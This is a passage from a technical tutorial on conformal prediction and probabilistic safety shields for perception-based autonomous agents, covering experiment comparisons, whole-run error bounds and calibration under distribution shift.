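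This requires a stronger assumption. The method counts the second reading as fresh evidence, which is correct only if the sensor's errors are independent between readings, given the state. If the camera keeps making the same mistake about the same patch of taxiway, the agent will grow more confident in a false belief. The conformal guarantee for a single frame doesn't depend on how errors in successive frames are related.

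On the other hand, β is more useful than average coverage because it limits the probability that the action is wrong given everything the agent has seen so far, as long as the error rates lie within their intervals and the model of the aircraft's movements is right. But the proven guarantee for the interval method over a whole run is weak, about 12% for 20 steps at β = 0.90.

Calculating the range exactly is impractical because the number of extreme cases can multiply with each step. The researchers therefore enclose it in a simpler shape, which in their tests is a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each state. This shape includes every possible belief and may also include impossible ones, so the shield can block a safe action but won't allow one that the exact range would have ruled out. They also tested a simpler shield that tracks a single belief and treats the estimated error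 rates as exact.

### The conformal shield against the interval method

The comparison reused the perception network from 2025. For each true state, the two researchers had the network's best guesses and the corresponding conformal sets, so both kinds of shield received matching information. A separate neural network, trained by trial and error without a shield, proposed each action. If the shield blocked the proposal, the aircraft took a random allowed action. If no action was allowed, the run counted as stuck. Each run lasted 20 steps, and the reported results cover 200 runs at each setting.

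Each shield faced two kinds of perception error. In the *random* condition, each run drew its error rates from anywhere within the confidence intervals. In the *adversarial* condition, every run used one fixed set of error rates from within the intervals, chosen by a search to make the aircraft fail as often as possible. The search targeted the shield that tracks a range of beliefs, and the other shields then faced the same rates, so these may not be the worst rates for the conformal shield.

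They varied the coverage target of the conformal shield and the threshold β of the other shields. For each shield, they picked the setting with the fewest failures and the setting with the most safe runs, which were sometimes the same.

| Errors | Shield | Setting | Chosen for | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Conformal | coverage 0.995 | fewest failures | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
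| Random | Conformal | coverage 0.95 | most safe runs | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Random | Range of beliefs | β = 0.90 | both | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Random | Single belief | β = 0.95 | both | 47% | 15% | 38% |
| Adversarial | Conformal | coverage 0.995 | fewest failures | 15.5% | 84% | 0.5% |
| Adversarial | Conformal | coverage 0.95 | most safe runs | 74.5% | 0% | 25.5% |
| Adversarial | Range of beliefs | β = 0.90 | fewest failures | 39% | 41% | 20% |
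| Adversarial | Range of beliefs | β = 0.80 | most safe runs | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| Adversarial | Single belief | β = 0.90 | both | 56% | 3% | 41% |

The conformal shield had the lowest failure rate in both conditions, mainly because it stopped the aircraft. At 0.995 coverage with random errors, 171 of the 200 runs got stuck, and 25 of the other 29 failed. At 0.95 coverage, the aircraft never got stuck, but it failed in three-quarters of its runs. None of these shields would be fit for a real aircraft, since even the best completed fewer than half of its runs.

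The choice between them depends on how bad it is to get stuck. Suppose a failure has a penalty of 1 and a stuck run has a penalty of c. With random errors, the conformal shield at 0.995 has a lower average penalty than the range of beliefs whenever c is below about 0.49. Stopping on a taxiway is surely less than half as bad as running off it, so the conformal shield is better by this measure. But an aircraft that never moves would do better still for any c below about 0.86, because the measure includes no reward for arriving. If completed runs are rewarded, the single belief starts to look attractive, although it fails nearly half the time.

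### How much the comparison shows

The conformal shield's 25% of safe runs and the 22% for the range of beliefs could easily differ by chance. The single belief's 38% is more clearly ahead, but each figure is the best of several settings, and the researchers tried six values of β and three coverage targets. The interval results may also come from fewer runs than stated. Their percentages are all whole numbers, and their published error margins match 100 runs rather than 200.

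The 75% failure rate at 0.95 coverage is higher than expected. In this comparison, the underlying shield allows only actions that can't take the aircraft out of the safe states, so a run can fail only after a prediction set has missed the true state. If the risk is the same at every step, losing 75% of runs in 20 steps means that roughly 6.7% fail per step, while 95% coverage of the complete state should allow at most 5% on average.

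Separate calibration of position and heading would account for this, because the two sets together could then miss the true state in up to 10% of frames. The way the experiment generates errors may also contribute. The confidence intervals include error rates well above those in the test images. For example, an error that never occurred in 55 images of a state can still have a rate of up to 6.5%. When a run draws more wrong guesses than the real network makes, it also draws the conformal sets that go with them, so coverage probably falls below its target. The range of beliefs is designed to allow for such error rates, but the conformal shield was calibrated without them.

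The researchers think the conformal shield got stuck in so many runs because it has no memory and ignores probabilities. Their other tests on the taxiing task support both explanations, although those tests used perception data from real taxiing images, so the results are not directly comparable. Probabilities without memory were not enough, since a shield that calculated probabilities from the current reading alone behaved much like the conformal one. At its most cautious setting, it failed in 8.5% of runs and got stuck in 91.5%, and at its most permissive useful setting, it failed in 64% and never got stuck. A shield that kept track of which states were still possible, but not how probable they were, got stuck in 91% of runs.

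With the same real-image data, the range of beliefs failed in 25.5% of runs, got stuck in 21.5% and completed 53%. This was far better than its result in the comparison with conformal sets, so performance depends heavily on the quality of the perception network. In a simulated pole-balancing task, where a single reading nearly identifies the state, every shield the researchers could run completed about 97% to 99% of its runs at its best setting. They tested the conformal shield only on taxiing, so its poor results come from one small model with 15 safe states.

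The experiment assumes that perception behaves the same way in use as it did when the engineers collected their data, so it does not test how well either method works in new conditions. The two researchers also designed the interval method. They had helped design the conformal shield too, so they had no obvious reason to handicap it, but people usually know best how to tune their newest method.

Computing time also matters for a moving aircraft. On the taxiing task with real-image data, updating a single belief and checking the actions took 9.4 microseconds per step, while doing the same with a range of beliefs took 83 milliseconds. In a larger simulated task with 344 states, using the range was too slow to be practical.

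A conformal shield could also use memory. The agent could work out which states it might have reached from its previous set and keep only those that also appear in the new one. This would shrink the sets and probably leave the aircraft stuck less often, but if one set missed the true state, later sets could miss it too. Neither experiment tests this version.

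## Adding up the errors over a whole run

In the taxiing comparison, the conformal shield with a 95% coverage target failed in about three-quarters of its 20-step runs. This is partly because a run of T steps has T chances for perception to miss the true state, and a single miss can cause an accident. Engineers therefore need a limit on the probability that anything goes wrong during the whole run.

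### Adding the miss rates

The simplest limit comes from the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the prediction set misses the true state with probability at most α at each step, then

P(no miss in the whole run) ≥ 1 − Tα.

For a run of 20 steps this is 0.90 at α = 0.005. At α = 0.05 it is zero, so it guarantees nothing.

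The union bound holds however the errors at different steps are related. Without information about that relationship, no better bound is possible. Suppose the track vehicle makes trips of 20 frames and its sets have exactly 95% coverage. The share of trips without a miss depends on how the misses are spread:

| Pattern of misses | Trips without a miss |
|---|---|
| Exactly one in every trip | 0% |
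| Independent from frame to frame | 36% |
| All in one trip out of 20, where every frame is a miss | 95% |

The engineers can use one threshold for all 20 steps, although frames late in a trip may be harder to read than early ones. To set it, they take one frame from a random step of each calibration trip. Average coverage then applies to a random step of a new trip, so the 20 steps' miss probabilities average at most α and add up to at most 20α, even if some steps are much worse than others.

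The calibration data must still support a very low miss rate. For 95% confidence over a trip of 20 steps, α must be 0.0025, which requires at least 399 calibration frames. A trip of 1,000 steps requires at least 19,999. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, consider this approach too conservative for planning or safety-critical use over long runs.

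### Why multiplying needs a stronger guarantee

It is tempting to multiply the coverage of the individual steps, which gives 0.95²⁰ = 0.36 where the union bound gives zero. The correct rule for multiplying is

P(no miss in T steps) = product over all steps t of P(no miss at step t, given no miss before t).

Each factor is the coverage at one step given what has already happened, and average coverage does not guarantee that each factor is at least 0.95. For example, the vehicle with exactly one miss in every trip is certain to have a miss on the 20th frame if it had none in the first 19, so the last factor is zero.

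The product would be a valid lower limit if the frames were independent draws from the calibration distribution. Consecutive frames usually aren't, because they share the same light, weather and stretch of track. When the miss rate is low, the product is also only slightly higher than the limit from the union bound. At α = 0.005, the two are 0.905 and 0.90.

The interval method from the taxiing comparison does have a valid product bound. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove that the agent stays in its safe states for T steps with probability at least (βγ)^T. β is the smallest acceptable probability that the true state allows the chosen action, and γ is the smallest probability that an allowed action keeps the agent in the safe states. Multiplying these probabilities across steps is valid because β applies given everything the agent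 has observed so far.

In the experiments γ was 1, so at β = 0.95 the bound for 20 steps is 0.36. Raising it to 0.90 would require a β of about 0.995. The bound also holds only if every interval for the perception error rates contains the true rate. The taxiing model has 16 states, including failure, and 16 possible readings, so there are 256 intervals. With a union bound, 95% confidence that all of them contain their true rates requires each to miss with a probability of at most about 0.0002, which makes the intervals wider and the shield stricter.

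### The risk that remains with perfect perception

An agent that always sees the true state can still fail, because its shield tolerates some risk in every action. For such an agent, Scarbro and colleagues prove that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)^T,

where λ is the shield risk limit. Over 20 steps this is 0.88 for λ = 0.1, 0.64 for λ = 0.05 and 0.02 for λ = 0.001.

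The theorem assumes that the run starts in a state where the shield allows some action, and that an agent that obeys the shield never reaches a stuck state.

A short version of the proof uses σ(s, a), the risk that the shield calculates for action a in state s. This risk includes the probability that the next state is unsafe. The shield allows an action only if its risk is at most λ, so an allowed action leads immediately to an unsafe state with probability at most λ. If the next state is safe, it also has an allowed action, because there are no stuck states, and the same argument applies again. The agent therefore gets through each step with probability at least 1 − λ, whatever happened before, so these bounds can be multiplied across steps.

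The bound does not depend on how many steps the shield looks ahead. Scarbro and colleagues show why with a small example. From its starting state, the agent could stay safe indefinitely, but the shield also allows an action that fails with probability λ, because it evaluates actions assuming the best possible choices afterwards. If the agent keeps taking this action, its probability of failure equals the bound, so no smaller bound can hold in general.

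Engineers can often tighten the bound for a particular system by lowering λ. In the earlier table of risks for the track vehicle, λ was 0.05, but the riskiest allowed action, creeping towards a person, had a risk of about 0.03. Setting λ to 0.03 would leave the list of allowed actions unchanged and reduce the bound for 20 steps from 0.64 to 0.46.

The assumption about stuck states is harder to satisfy. Scarbro and colleagues construct a system in which an allowed action leads to a stuck state with probability arbitrarily close to one, even with perfect perception. In that system, either a longer lookahead or a different λ makes the stuck states unreachable. If the agent hands over control as soon as it is stuck, the bound still limits the probability of failure up to that moment.

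### A bound for an agent with prediction sets

Scarbro and colleagues leave a whole-run guarantee for imperfect perception to future work. The bound derived here follows from their theorem in a few steps, but it has not itself been published.

We can compare the real run with an imagined one that has the same starting state, frames, actions and chance events. The two runs agree until perception first misses the true state. From that step on, the imagined agent sees the true state and takes only actions that this state allows, while the real agent keeps using its prediction sets.

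- Before the first miss, every set contains the true state, so the true state allows every action taken. The imagined agent therefore never takes a forbidden action, and it fails with probability at most 1 − (1 − λ)^T.
- If there is no miss, the two runs are identical. The real run can therefore fail only if the imagined run fails or perception misses the true state at least once.

Adding the two probabilities gives

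P(the real run reaches an unsafe state) ≤ 1 − (1 − λ)^T + the sum of the miss probabilities at the T steps.

This argument needs a slightly more general theorem than the published one. In Scarbro and colleagues' proof, the agent can change its policy from step to step, but each policy chooses an action from the current state alone. The imagined agent's choices also depend on the frames and on earlier events. The proof still works because its key inequality holds for each state and each action allowed there, so the probability that the next state is unsafe is at most λ however the agent chooses among the allowed actions, even at random.

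The combined bound rests on four assumptions:

- The run starts in a state with an allowed action, and an agent that sees the true state and obeys the shield never gets stuck.
- For every prediction set that can occur, the agent takes an action that all the states in the set allow. This includes any fallback action.
- The transition probabilities are right and depend only on the current state and action. Rain that blurs the camera and also lengthens the braking distance would violate this, unless the model includes rain in the state.
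- The miss probabilities are those of the agent in operation, with its shield switched on. Frames collected under a different policy may not provide them, a problem that the next section takes up.

For a run of 20 steps with a miss rate of 0.005 per step, the bound is:

| Shield risk limit λ | Risk tolerated by the shield | Risk from misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
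| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The upper row corresponds to the strictest settings in the 2025 taxiing experiment, so the bound would have been almost useless there. Most of the total in the lower row comes from perception, so a stricter shield would hardly reduce it. To bring the total down to 0.05 with λ = 0.001, the engineers would need a miss rate of about 0.0015 and at least 666 calibration frames.

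The bound is too pessimistic because it counts every miss as an accident. Only misses that lead to an action forbidden by the true state matter, and using the probabilities of those misses alone gives a smaller, equally valid bound. But the engineers would have to estimate those probabilities for the particular decision program and re-estimate them whenever its rules changed.

### Calibrating on whole runs

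The engineers can avoid adding up miss rates by treating each trip as a single example. They label every frame of a calibration trip and keep the largest score that any frame's true label received. They do this for n trips and set the threshold from these n scores in the usual way. In a new trip, every prediction set contains the true label exactly when the trip's largest true-label score is no higher than the threshold. If the trips are exchangeable, this happens with probability at least 1 − α, where α is now the miss rate for a whole trip.

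The frames within a trip may depend on one another in any way. Only the trips have to be exchangeable, which is much easier to defend for a vehicle that runs the same route every day. The guarantee also covers shorter trips if they are like the beginning of a calibration trip, because leaving out frames cannot increase the largest score. Longer trips need new calibration data.

The combined bound uses the miss rate for the whole run instead of the sum of the miss rates at each step. With λ = 0.001 and a 5% chance of at least one miss during the trip, the total for 20 steps is about 0.07.

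Whole-run calibration requires more labelling. A 5% miss rate requires at least 19 labelled frames if it applies to single frames, but at least 19 complete trips, or 380 labelled frames, if it applies to trips of 20 frames. The union bound requires a similar number of labelled frames, 399, but they have to come from different trips, so whole-run calibration is attractive when trips are hard to collect and frames are easy to label. With only 19 trips, the threshold would be the largest of all 380 scores, and one badly misread frame could make every set contain all three labels. Calibrating on 1,000 trips would make the result much more stable but would require 20,000 labelled frames.

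Whole-run calibration gives smaller sets than the union bound when errors cluster. If the network misreads one tunnel in ten consecutive frames, the union bound counts ten possible misses, while whole-run calibration counts the tunnel once because it uses only the largest score in the run. If the frames in a trip were independent and the calibration set large, the two thresholds would be almost the same, near the 99.74th percentile of the single-frame scores for whole-run calibration and at the 99.75th for the union bound.

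### Carrying a set forward

A conformal shield with memory, an idea from the end of the last section, keeps a set of states in which the agent might be and updates it at each step:

new set = (states reachable from the old set by the action taken) ∩ (prediction set for the new frame).

If the old set contained the true state and the new prediction set does too, the updated set also contains it.

The taxiing model shows how much this can help. Suppose we know the aircraft is on the centreline, facing straight ahead, and the controller tells it to go straight. The aircraft may go straight, left or right, so it ends up in one of three states: on the centreline and facing straight ahead, left of it and angled left, or right of it and angled right. Perception then returns the positions {centreline, left} and the headings {angled left, angled right}. Only one of the four combinations is reachable,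 so the aircraft must be left of the centreline and angled left.

A shield that used only the current frame would have to consider all four. If it counted only immediate failures and used λ = 0.2, it would allow the aircraft only to go straight, which would probably take it to the far left edge. With the smaller set, the shield also allows a right turn, which would straighten the aircraft.

But suppose the prediction set was wrong and the aircraft was still on the centreline, facing straight ahead. The agent turns right to correct an error that doesn't exist, and the aircraft ends up right of the centreline and angled right. The next frame gives the positions {left, right} and the headings {straight, angled right}. This set contains the true state, but the agent's old set contained only "left of the centreline, angled left", and the only new combination reachable from there is "left of the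 centreline, straight". The agent therefore calculates that another right turn is harmless, although it would make the aircraft fail with probability 0.90. A shield using only the latest frame would have forbidden the turn.

One miss can therefore exclude the true state for many steps, even if every later prediction set is correct. The probability that the updated set excludes the true state at step t can be up to tα. At α = 0.005, the updated set's guaranteed coverage at step 20 is only 0.90, while the prediction set for that frame still has a coverage of 0.995. The whole-run bound stays the same, because if no prediction set in the run misses the true state, every updated set is also correct.

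An empty updated set means that an earlier set missed the true state or that the transition model is wrong. The agent should then raise an alarm and start again from a larger set. It can also limit the effect of a miss by using only the last few frames. With a window of three frames, a miss stops affecting the updated set after three steps, and that set's miss rate is at most 3α.

Nobody seems to have tested this method with conformal sets. The nearest evidence comes from the taxiing comparison, where the shield that tracked possible states without their probabilities nearly always got stuck. According to Scarbro and Mangal, no set of possible states in that model offered a winning strategy. Their shield kept every state that could have produced a reading, however rarely. Conformal sets leave out some of these states, so the set of possible states would probably shrink faster, but it would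 occasionally miss the true state.

### Error bounds that depend on the state

Engineers can also use *reachability analysis* before deployment. It starts from all possible initial states and computes a set of states for each later step. Each set is certain to contain the system's state if the sensor errors stay within given limits. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, the run is safe under the same condition.

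Conformal prediction can supply the limits. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, study agents with known dynamics and a known controller, whose perception network estimates a quantity such as position. They treat the estimate as the true value plus an unknown error, and calibrate on whole runs to find an error limit that holds throughout a new run with probability at least 1 − α. The state can leave the sets computed from this limit only if the error has exceeded the limit at some earlier step, so the sets contain the whole run with probability at least 1 − α.

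A single error limit for the whole run tends to be too large, because perception is usually much worse in some situations than in others. An earlier method by Cleaveland and colleagues (2024) gives each time step its own limit, which works well if the difficult moments come at the same point in every run. Waite and colleagues argue that errors often depend more on the state than on the time. For example, a camera image blurs at high speed no matter when in the run that happens.

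They therefore divide the possible states into M regions and calibrate an error limit for each one. A run's score in a region is its largest error while the agent is there. Each region is allowed a miss rate of α/M, so by the union bound the total miss rate is at most α. With α = 0.05 and seven regions, each limit needs at least 139 calibration runs. Calibrating each of the experiment's 90 time steps separately would have raised that minimum to 1,799.

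Waite and colleagues search for good region boundaries with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly alters the best candidates. The search favours small limits in regions that the agent visits often and early in the run, because early errors grow as the analysis carries them forward. The guarantee remains valid because the search uses separate runs from those that set the final limits.

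The test case was Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a car with a weak engine has to reverse up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. A network estimated the car's position from images, while the controller received the exact speed. The researchers simulated 4,000 runs with blurred images. They used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to calibrate the error limits and 2,000 for testing. The target was 95% confidence over 90 steps. These are the largest reachable sets at any step and the average computing times:

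| Method | Regions | Largest set | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits by time step | none | 0.225 | 1,044 |
| Equal regions | 7 | 0.203 | 9,745 |
| Optimised regions | 3 | 0.203 | 2,084 |
| Optimised regions | 7 | 0.115 | 5,249 |

Seven optimised regions roughly halved the largest set but took five times as long. A reachable set that overlaps two regions has two error limits, so the analysis has to follow each branch separately. With only two regions, the largest set was at least 0.448, about twice the size of the time-based one. State-dependent limits therefore help only if the regions separate easy states from hard ones well enough to make up for the lower miss rate in each.

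Geng and colleagues extend the method to regions in several dimensions and let the miss rates differ between regions, as long as they add up to α. They repeated the Mountain Car test with this version. The widths of the reachable sets, added up over all 90 steps, came to 4.360 in their best result, compared with 5.508 for the best time-based limits. The computation again took about five times as long. Letting the miss rates differ made little difference. It reduced the total from 4.933 to 4.841 with six regions and did not reduce it with seven.

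In the same comparison, the error limits held throughout 95.2% of test runs for the state-dependent method and 94.2% for the time-based one. The time-based figure is well within the variation to expect from 2,000 test runs and a single calibration, though Geng and colleagues present the difference as a further advantage of the state-dependent method. That method's smaller sets are better evidence in its favor, and Geng and colleagues also report much smaller sets than the time-based method's for a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers using a laser scanner.

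To keep the number of branches manageable, Geng and colleagues group similar reachable sets and enclose each group in one larger set. This can't exclude a reachable state, so the guarantee still holds, but the larger sets may include states the agent could never reach. Mountain Car never exceeded their limit of 300 branches, so it did not test this trade-off.

The perception network was trained on images without blur, so both papers describe the blurred images as a test of changed conditions. But the calibration runs had the same blur as the test runs, so the experiments do not show what happens when conditions change after calibration. The guarantee also applies only to the controller that produced the calibration runs.

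The track vehicle could use the same idea with its three labels as the regions. For each trip in which a person appears, the engineers would record the largest score of the label "person" over the frames that show one, and they would use these scores to set a threshold for that label alone. They would do the same for the other labels, and a new frame's set would include each label whose score is within its own threshold. The whole-run miss rates could then reflect the harm of missing each label, such as 0.01 for person and 0.02 each for clear and object, totaling 0.05. The 0.01 rate would require at least 99 calibration trips with a person on the track, which the engineers would probably have to stage.

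## When deployment differs from the calibration data

The coverage guarantee assumes that the calibration examples Z₁, …, Zₙ and the new example Zₙ₊₁ are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Each example is an image with its true label. If the n + 1 examples were shuffled, no one could pick out the one from deployment more reliably than by guessing at random.

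Independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for exchangeability. The 20 shuffled frames in the earlier example were exchangeable but not independent. If 20 frames are independent but the first 19 come from clear days and the last comes from a foggy one, the last will tend to have the highest score, and the ranking argument fails.

An agent can break exchangeability in three ways:

- **Its actions change which states it visits.** A cautious vehicle spends more time in front of obstacles than the one that collected the calibration data. Scarbro and Mangal call this *control-based shift*.
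- **Successive observations are correlated.** Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene.
- **Conditions change how a state looks.** A person in fog gives a different image from a person in sunlight. Scarbro and Mangal call this *deployment shift*.

The harm from correlation depends on how the engineers collect their data. The guarantee holds if they take one frame from a random step of each trip or calibrate on whole trips, as in the last section. If they take 19 consecutive frames from one sunny trip, they have little more than a single example, and a frame from another day is not exchangeable with those 19.

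Correlated images do not always produce correlated scores. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) analyses a series in which each input resembles the one before it, but the noise in the outcomes is independent. Swapping two examples would be easy to detect from the inputs but almost impossible to detect from the errors of a model fitted to enough data. Conformal prediction uses only the errors, so its coverage barely drops. By the same reasoning, similar scenery in successive frames has little effect on coverage if the network's errors do not depend on the scenery.

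### When the agent changes the mix of states

Suppose the track has only two states, clear and blocked, and the vehicle's sets have a coverage target of 95%. They contain the true state in 99% of clear frames but in only 70% of blocked ones. On the calibration trips, a crew removed obstacles quickly, so only 10% of frames showed a blocked track. Average coverage was

0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 96.1%.

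In service there is no crew. The vehicle stops in front of an obstacle and keeps filming it until someone arrives, so 40% of its frames now show a blocked track. Coverage falls to

0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 87.4%.

Coverage has dropped below the target because the vehicle follows its stopping rule, even though the network and the appearance of obstacles have not changed.

The drop could be larger, because all the misses may fall in one rare state. With an average miss rate of 5%, coverage in a state that makes up 10% of the calibration frames could be as low as 50%. An agent that spent all its time in that state would then have only 50% coverage.

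This is why Scarbro and colleagues leave the one-step guarantee unproved for their shielded agent. In their theory, the calibration data come from an unshielded agent that chooses actions uniformly at random, but they want the guarantee to hold for the shielded agent under the least safe policy. The images in their experiment came from random positions on the taxiway, so they matched neither agent.

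They propose a loop to bring the calibration data closer to what the shielded agent sees:

1. Calibrate the prediction sets on the initial data.
2. Simulate the shielded agent with these sets and collect new calibration data from its runs.
3. Recalibrate on the new data and repeat.

Scarbro and colleagues leave this loop to future work, and it may not converge. A new threshold changes the prediction sets, which changes the actions the shield allows, the states the agent visits and therefore the threshold it needs. If larger sets make the track vehicle stop more often in front of obstacles, it collects more blocked frames, which may require an even higher threshold. The loop's data also come from one controller, whereas the guarantee is meant to cover the worst policy the shield permits.

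The engineers can still test the miss rate directly. They stop the loop, fix the threshold and run the vehicle on new, independent trips, checking one random frame from each. If they find no miss in 59 trips, they can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5% for this vehicle with this controller. Changing the decision rules would require a new test.

### Calibrating each state separately

*Per-state calibration* gives each label its own threshold, so coverage is at least 1 − α for each state and therefore for any mix of states. In the two-state example with α = 0.05, clear and blocked frames each have at least 95% coverage, so any mixture of them does too.

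This works as long as each state keeps looking the same. Scarbro and Mangal point out that a new control policy changes how often an agent visits a state but not the probability of an observation given that state. Strictly, that is true only if the state includes everything about the agent's situation that affects the image. The label "person" covers someone 50 metres away and someone five metres away. A vehicle that creeps towards people will see more of them close up than one that always stops, so its images of "person" will be different. The engineers could split the label into "person near" and "person far", but each new label needs its own calibration data.

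The usual guarantee can also fail in a closed loop because it averages over calibration datasets, while the threshold affects where the agent goes. An unlucky calibration could set the threshold for "person" too low, and that low threshold could also send the vehicle towards people more often. The "probably approximately correct" form of the guarantee avoids this problem. If, with high confidence, every state has a true miss rate of at most α once the thresholds are fixed, the mix of states no longer matters. This form also provides the miss probabilities during operation that the whole-run bound in the last section requires, provided that how each state looks does not depend on what happened earlier in the run.

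The main drawback is the amount of data required. A miss rate of 0.01 requires at least 99 calibration examples per state, or 1,485 for the 15 states of the taxiing model. Scarbro and colleagues had 825, an average of 55 per state. With 55 examples, the lowest miss rate that gives a finite threshold is 1/56, or about 1.8%, so at α = 0.01 every set would contain all 15 states.

The "probably approximately correct" form requires far more examples. To be 95% confident that all 15 states have a miss rate of at most 0.01, the engineers would need at least 568 examples per state, or 8,520 in total. The whole dataset has only 5,500 images, so it would be too small even if none were set aside for training.

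A compromise that needs less data is to set one threshold for each of the five positions and one for each of the three headings. This leaves an average of 165 examples per position and 275 per heading, enough for a miss rate of 0.01 in each. The two miss rates add up to 0.02 for the complete state, though, and the coverage for a position is an average over the three headings. If the shielded aircraft is angled to one side at some position more often than in the calibration data, coverage at that position can still fall.

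### Reweighting the calibration data

If the engineers know how the inputs have changed, they can give more weight to the calibration frames that resemble those in service. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, prove that this restores coverage when the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not. The weight of an input x is the likelihood ratio

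w(x) = (probability density of x in deployment) / (probability density of x in calibration).

The threshold is the smallest score such that the calibration frames scoring at or below it hold at least 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the new frame's weight. The method assigns this frame an infinite score because its true score is unknown.

Suppose two of the track vehicle's 19 calibration frames show dusk, with scores of 0.66 and 0.82, and the other 17 show daylight. Dusk made up 10% of frames when the engineers collected the data but makes up 40% in service. Within each kind of light, frames look as they did before. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4 for dusk and 2/3 for daylight. Only the relative sizes matter, so the weights can be 6 and 1.

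The calibration frames then have a total weight of 29, and a new dusk frame brings it to 35. At α = 0.2, the scores up to the threshold must have a total weight of at least 28. The threshold is therefore 0.82, where the weight reaches exactly 28. With a new daylight frame instead, the total is 30, the required weight is 24, and the threshold is still 0.82. Without the weights, the threshold was 0.52. The higher threshold expands the set for the uncertain frame in the earlier examples from {clear} to {clear, person}.

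At α = 0.1, the threshold for a new dusk frame must cover a weight of 31.5, but the calibration frames have a total weight of only 29, so the threshold is infinite and the vehicle gets the full set. Weighting makes the calibration data less informative because a few frames have much of the total weight. A common estimate of the *effective sample size* is the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares, which here is 29²/89, or about 9.4 frames instead of 19.

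Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aerofoils, with a coverage target of 90%. They created a shifted test set by oversampling certain inputs, and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits of the data:

| Test data | Weights | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | none | 90.2% |
| Shifted | none | 82.2% |
| Shifted | true likelihood ratio | 90.8% |
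| Shifted | estimated likelihood ratio | 91.0% |

To estimate the ratio, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from deployment inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of coming from deployment, its weight is p/(1 − p). This needs no labels from deployment, which is a major advantage for a vehicle that never learns the true state. But even with only five input variables in the aerofoil data, one of the two classifiers sometimes returned a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so they limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Camera images have many thousands of variables, so a classifier could probably tell most deployment images from calibration images with near certainty.

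Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a way to avoid this problem when a simple factor, such as the time of day, causes the whole change in the inputs. The engineers then need only the likelihood ratio for that factor, as in the dusk example.

Input weighting cannot correct for fog if no calibration frame shows fog, because the ratio then divides by zero. It is also the wrong correction when the agent changes how often each state occurs. If more of the vehicle's frames contain obstacles, the same blurred image is more likely to show an obstacle than before, so the probability of the label given the image has changed. The weight for each state should then be its frequency in service divided by its frequency in the calibration data, which gives four for blocked frames and two thirds for clear ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat both cases with the same weighted algorithm. Weighting by state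 can use all the calibration frames, so it may need less data than per-state calibration. But the engineers must know the state frequencies in service and update the weights whenever the agent's behaviour changes those frequencies.

### How much coverage a change can cost

Often nobody knows the likelihood ratio, but the engineers may have reason to believe that the change is small. Barber and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting loss of coverage in terms of *total variation distance*, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

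Their method gives each calibration example a weight between 0 and 1, chosen in advance, and the new example a weight of 1. Let w̃ᵢ be the weight of example i divided by the total. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the list of scores in its original order and the list after example i and the new example swap places. If the examples are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and nothing is lost, whatever the weights. With equal weights, the formula also covers ordinary conformal prediction.

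If the examples are independent, dᵢ is at most 2t − t², where t is the distance between the distributions of example i and the new example. In the two-state example, the share of blocked frames rises from 10% to 40%, so t is 0.30 and the bound allows a loss of up to 51 percentage points. The actual drop was 8.7 points. For a threshold fixed before deployment, the loss is at most t, or 30 points, because no event's probability can differ by more than t between the two distributions. This bound is still far too loose to be useful here.

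The bound is more helpful for slow drift. Suppose each example's distribution differs from the new example's by at most ε times the number of steps between them, and the weights are multiplied by ρ for each step into the past. The loss is then at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ε = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.99, that is two percentage points. A smaller ρ reduces the possible loss but also the effective amount of data. At ρ = 0.99, the new example always has at least 1% of the total weight, so any α below 0.01 gives an infinite threshold.

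After a sudden change, the loss in coverage is at most ρᵏ, where k is the number of calibration examples collected since the change. With ρ = 0.99, this bound is about 37 percentage points after 100 examples and about five after 300. These examples need true labels, which a vehicle that has just entered fog does not have.

Barber and colleagues compared three methods on simulated data and on records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. The first was ordinary conformal prediction. The second gave recent scores more weight, and the third also gave recent data more weight when fitting the model. The target was 90%:

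| Data | Ordinary | Weighted scores | Weighted scores and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, two sudden changes | 83.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Simulated, gradual drift | 83.8% | 88.8% | 90.7% |
| Electricity, original order | 85.2% | 89.0% | 89.3% |
| Electricity, shuffled | 89.9% | 90.8% | 90.8% |

Shuffling the records keeps the same data but makes them exchangeable, and ordinary conformal prediction then reaches its target coverage. Time order therefore accounts for the whole shortfall in the row above. The ordinary method's coverage fell steeply after each sudden change and recovered later, which the averages don't show.

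The additive form of the bound is a serious limitation for a safety-critical agent. Losing two percentage points of coverage raises a miss rate of 0.10 to 0.12, but it raises a miss rate of 0.005 to 0.025, five times the target. The engineers also need outside knowledge to argue that the distances are small. Barber and colleagues say that if a new example comes from a distribution unlike anything in the calibration data, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

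### When the agent's choices produce the data

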